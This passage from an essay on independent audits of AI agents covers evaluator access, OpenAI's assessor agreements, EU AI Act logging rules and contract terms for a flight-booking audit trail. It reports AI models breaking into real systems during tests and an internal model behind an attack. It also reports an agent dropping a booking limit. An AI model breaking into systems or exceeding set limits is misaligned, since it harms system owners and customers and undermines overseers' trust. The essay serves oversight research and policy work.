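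Money seems to be a smaller problem than access. METR's *Updates* page reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But according to its home page, AI companies have also provided access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Even a well-funded auditor can depend on the organisation it audits for access, which it cannot buy elsewhere. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale requires enforceable access for the top grade for control, so METR falls below that grade.

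OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The terms for one assessor, Apollo Research, address some of the problems above. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

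Under a further clause, Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The clause protects OpenAI from an employee's careless remark, but it also lets the company keep an employee's warning out of the report if no document supports it.

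Voluntary access can still turn up things the company missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into real systems during tests. The search, run by AI, found three. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. If METR had received only the results of the first search, it would have had no obvious way to know that a case was missing.

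### What an investigator needs to see and run

METR set out its own requirements in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports, it wants outside investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct what happened
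- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for instance to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training

For the deepest investigations, METR also suggests retraining a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

The August investigation met only some of these conditions. The investigators had transcripts and could question staff, but they could not run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. There may have been good safety reasons for this, but it prevented outsiders from testing what the model would have done in slightly different circumstances.

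The new agreement between OpenAI and METR goes further. For OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards successful behaviour, METR will be able to sample *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different stages of training. An investigator can use these to look for the point at which an unwanted behaviour appeared. METR will also see OpenAI's monitoring records and transcripts from training and testing, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits.

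An investigator of the flight booking would need less. They would have to be able to send test requests to the version of the agency's agent that handled the booking, to see how often it dropped a limit. If the agency had since updated the agent, tests on the new version might show nothing wrong.

Computing capacity also affects an audit's independence. The August investigation relied on free credits and unusually high usage limits from OpenAI, and METR did most of the analysis with an OpenAI model. An auditee that gives the auditor credits for its own models encourages the auditor to use a model that may miss the same problems the auditee does. An auditor with its own computing budget could choose another vendor, but it would have to send the auditee's confidential records to that vendor or run a model on its own machines.

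Companies can reasonably object to all this access because an auditor can leak. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed its publicly accessible systems in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either. Its precautions include letting researchers view transcripts only from models they have permission to work with (METR, 2026). An auditor that served a whole federation would hold secrets from every member, which would make it a more attractive target than any one of them.

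### What the rules require

Article 21 of the EU's AI Act lets national authorities demand the automatic logs of a high-risk AI system if they give reasons, but it does not give trading partners or customers that right. Booking flights is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the authorities could not use this article to get the logs in the flight case.

Article 12 requires logging. For most systems, it specifies what the logs must be useful for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but not which events they must contain. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider of the system and the organisation that uses it to retain the logs they control, generally for at least six months. None of these articles requires hash chains, signatures or outside witnesses. Article 15 requires protection against unauthorised third parties who try to manipulate the system, but a company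 that edits its own log is not a third party. Under these rules alone, an auditor could receive logs with an evidence grade of only 1.

The Act also requires less outside checking than people often assume. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, but they can work for the company that uses it. Article 43 covers conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

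When an outside assessor is necessary, Article 31 requires it to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It has no rule on whether the assessor's own AI tools can run on the provider's model, and it allows the assessor to use the systems it assesses if it needs them for its operations. An assessor could therefore be legally independent and still get the lowest grade for what it shares with the auditee.

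Most of these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, because a 2026 amendment postponed them by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for AI in regulated products.

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, covers the bodies that certify companies' systems for managing AI. Their certificates concern a company's procedures, so they do not establish what an agent did in a particular case. The standard builds on the general rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which list "shared resources" among the relationships that can threaten impartiality. A strict reader could apply that phrase to a shared language model, but the rules date from 2015, before anyone used language models for auditing.

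AI developers have also made voluntary promises. Anthropic says companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company that makes such a pledge must still negotiate what the auditor may see.

### What a contract between the companies would have to settle

Nobody is clearly responsible for an audit trail that crosses several companies. The AI Act requires each company to keep the logs that are under its own control, which leaves out the links between companies. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, but the agreement is meant to help the provider comply with the Act. The Singapore Consensus would make whoever coordinates the agents responsible, but it has no legal force, and nobody coordinates the agents in the flight case.

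The companies would therefore have to divide the responsibility by contract. For flight bookings, the terms might look like this:

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Who can start an audit? | Any company in the chain, or a customer with a complaint |
| Who keeps the trail together? | Each company passes on the shared identifiers and confirms each request it receives |
| Which records must a company produce? | All those for the disputed booking, with a statement of anything left out |
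| Who picks a wider sample? | The auditor, at random |
| How long do the companies keep records? | Until one year after the flight |
| What can the auditor read? | The full text of requests and model responses, without payment details |
| Can the auditor run the agent? | Yes, in the version that handled the booking |
| Which model can the auditor use? | One that none of the companies' agents in the dispute runs on |
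| Who can edit the report? | The companies can remove trade secrets, and the auditor can describe what they removed and whether the verdict depends on it |
| What happens if a record is missing? | The company that should have kept it pays, unless other evidence clears it |

Copying the legal minimum would be a mistake. For example, the retention period would be too short for some airline tickets, which airlines sell almost a year ahead. A passenger who discovered at the airport that a ticket was wrong could find that the companies had legally deleted every record of the booking months earlier.

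The rule on missing records probably matters most, because it removes the reward for keeping poor records. It has to allow for honest accidents, but not so generously that any lost record can be excused as one.

The companies also need to agree on the terms before any dispute, while none of them knows which side it will be on. After the passenger complains, the agency knows that G1 would harm it and has good reason to negotiate for a narrower audit. The passenger takes no part in these negotiations. If the companies alone could start an audit, they could avoid trouble by never asking for one, so the original contract has to give the customer the right to start one.
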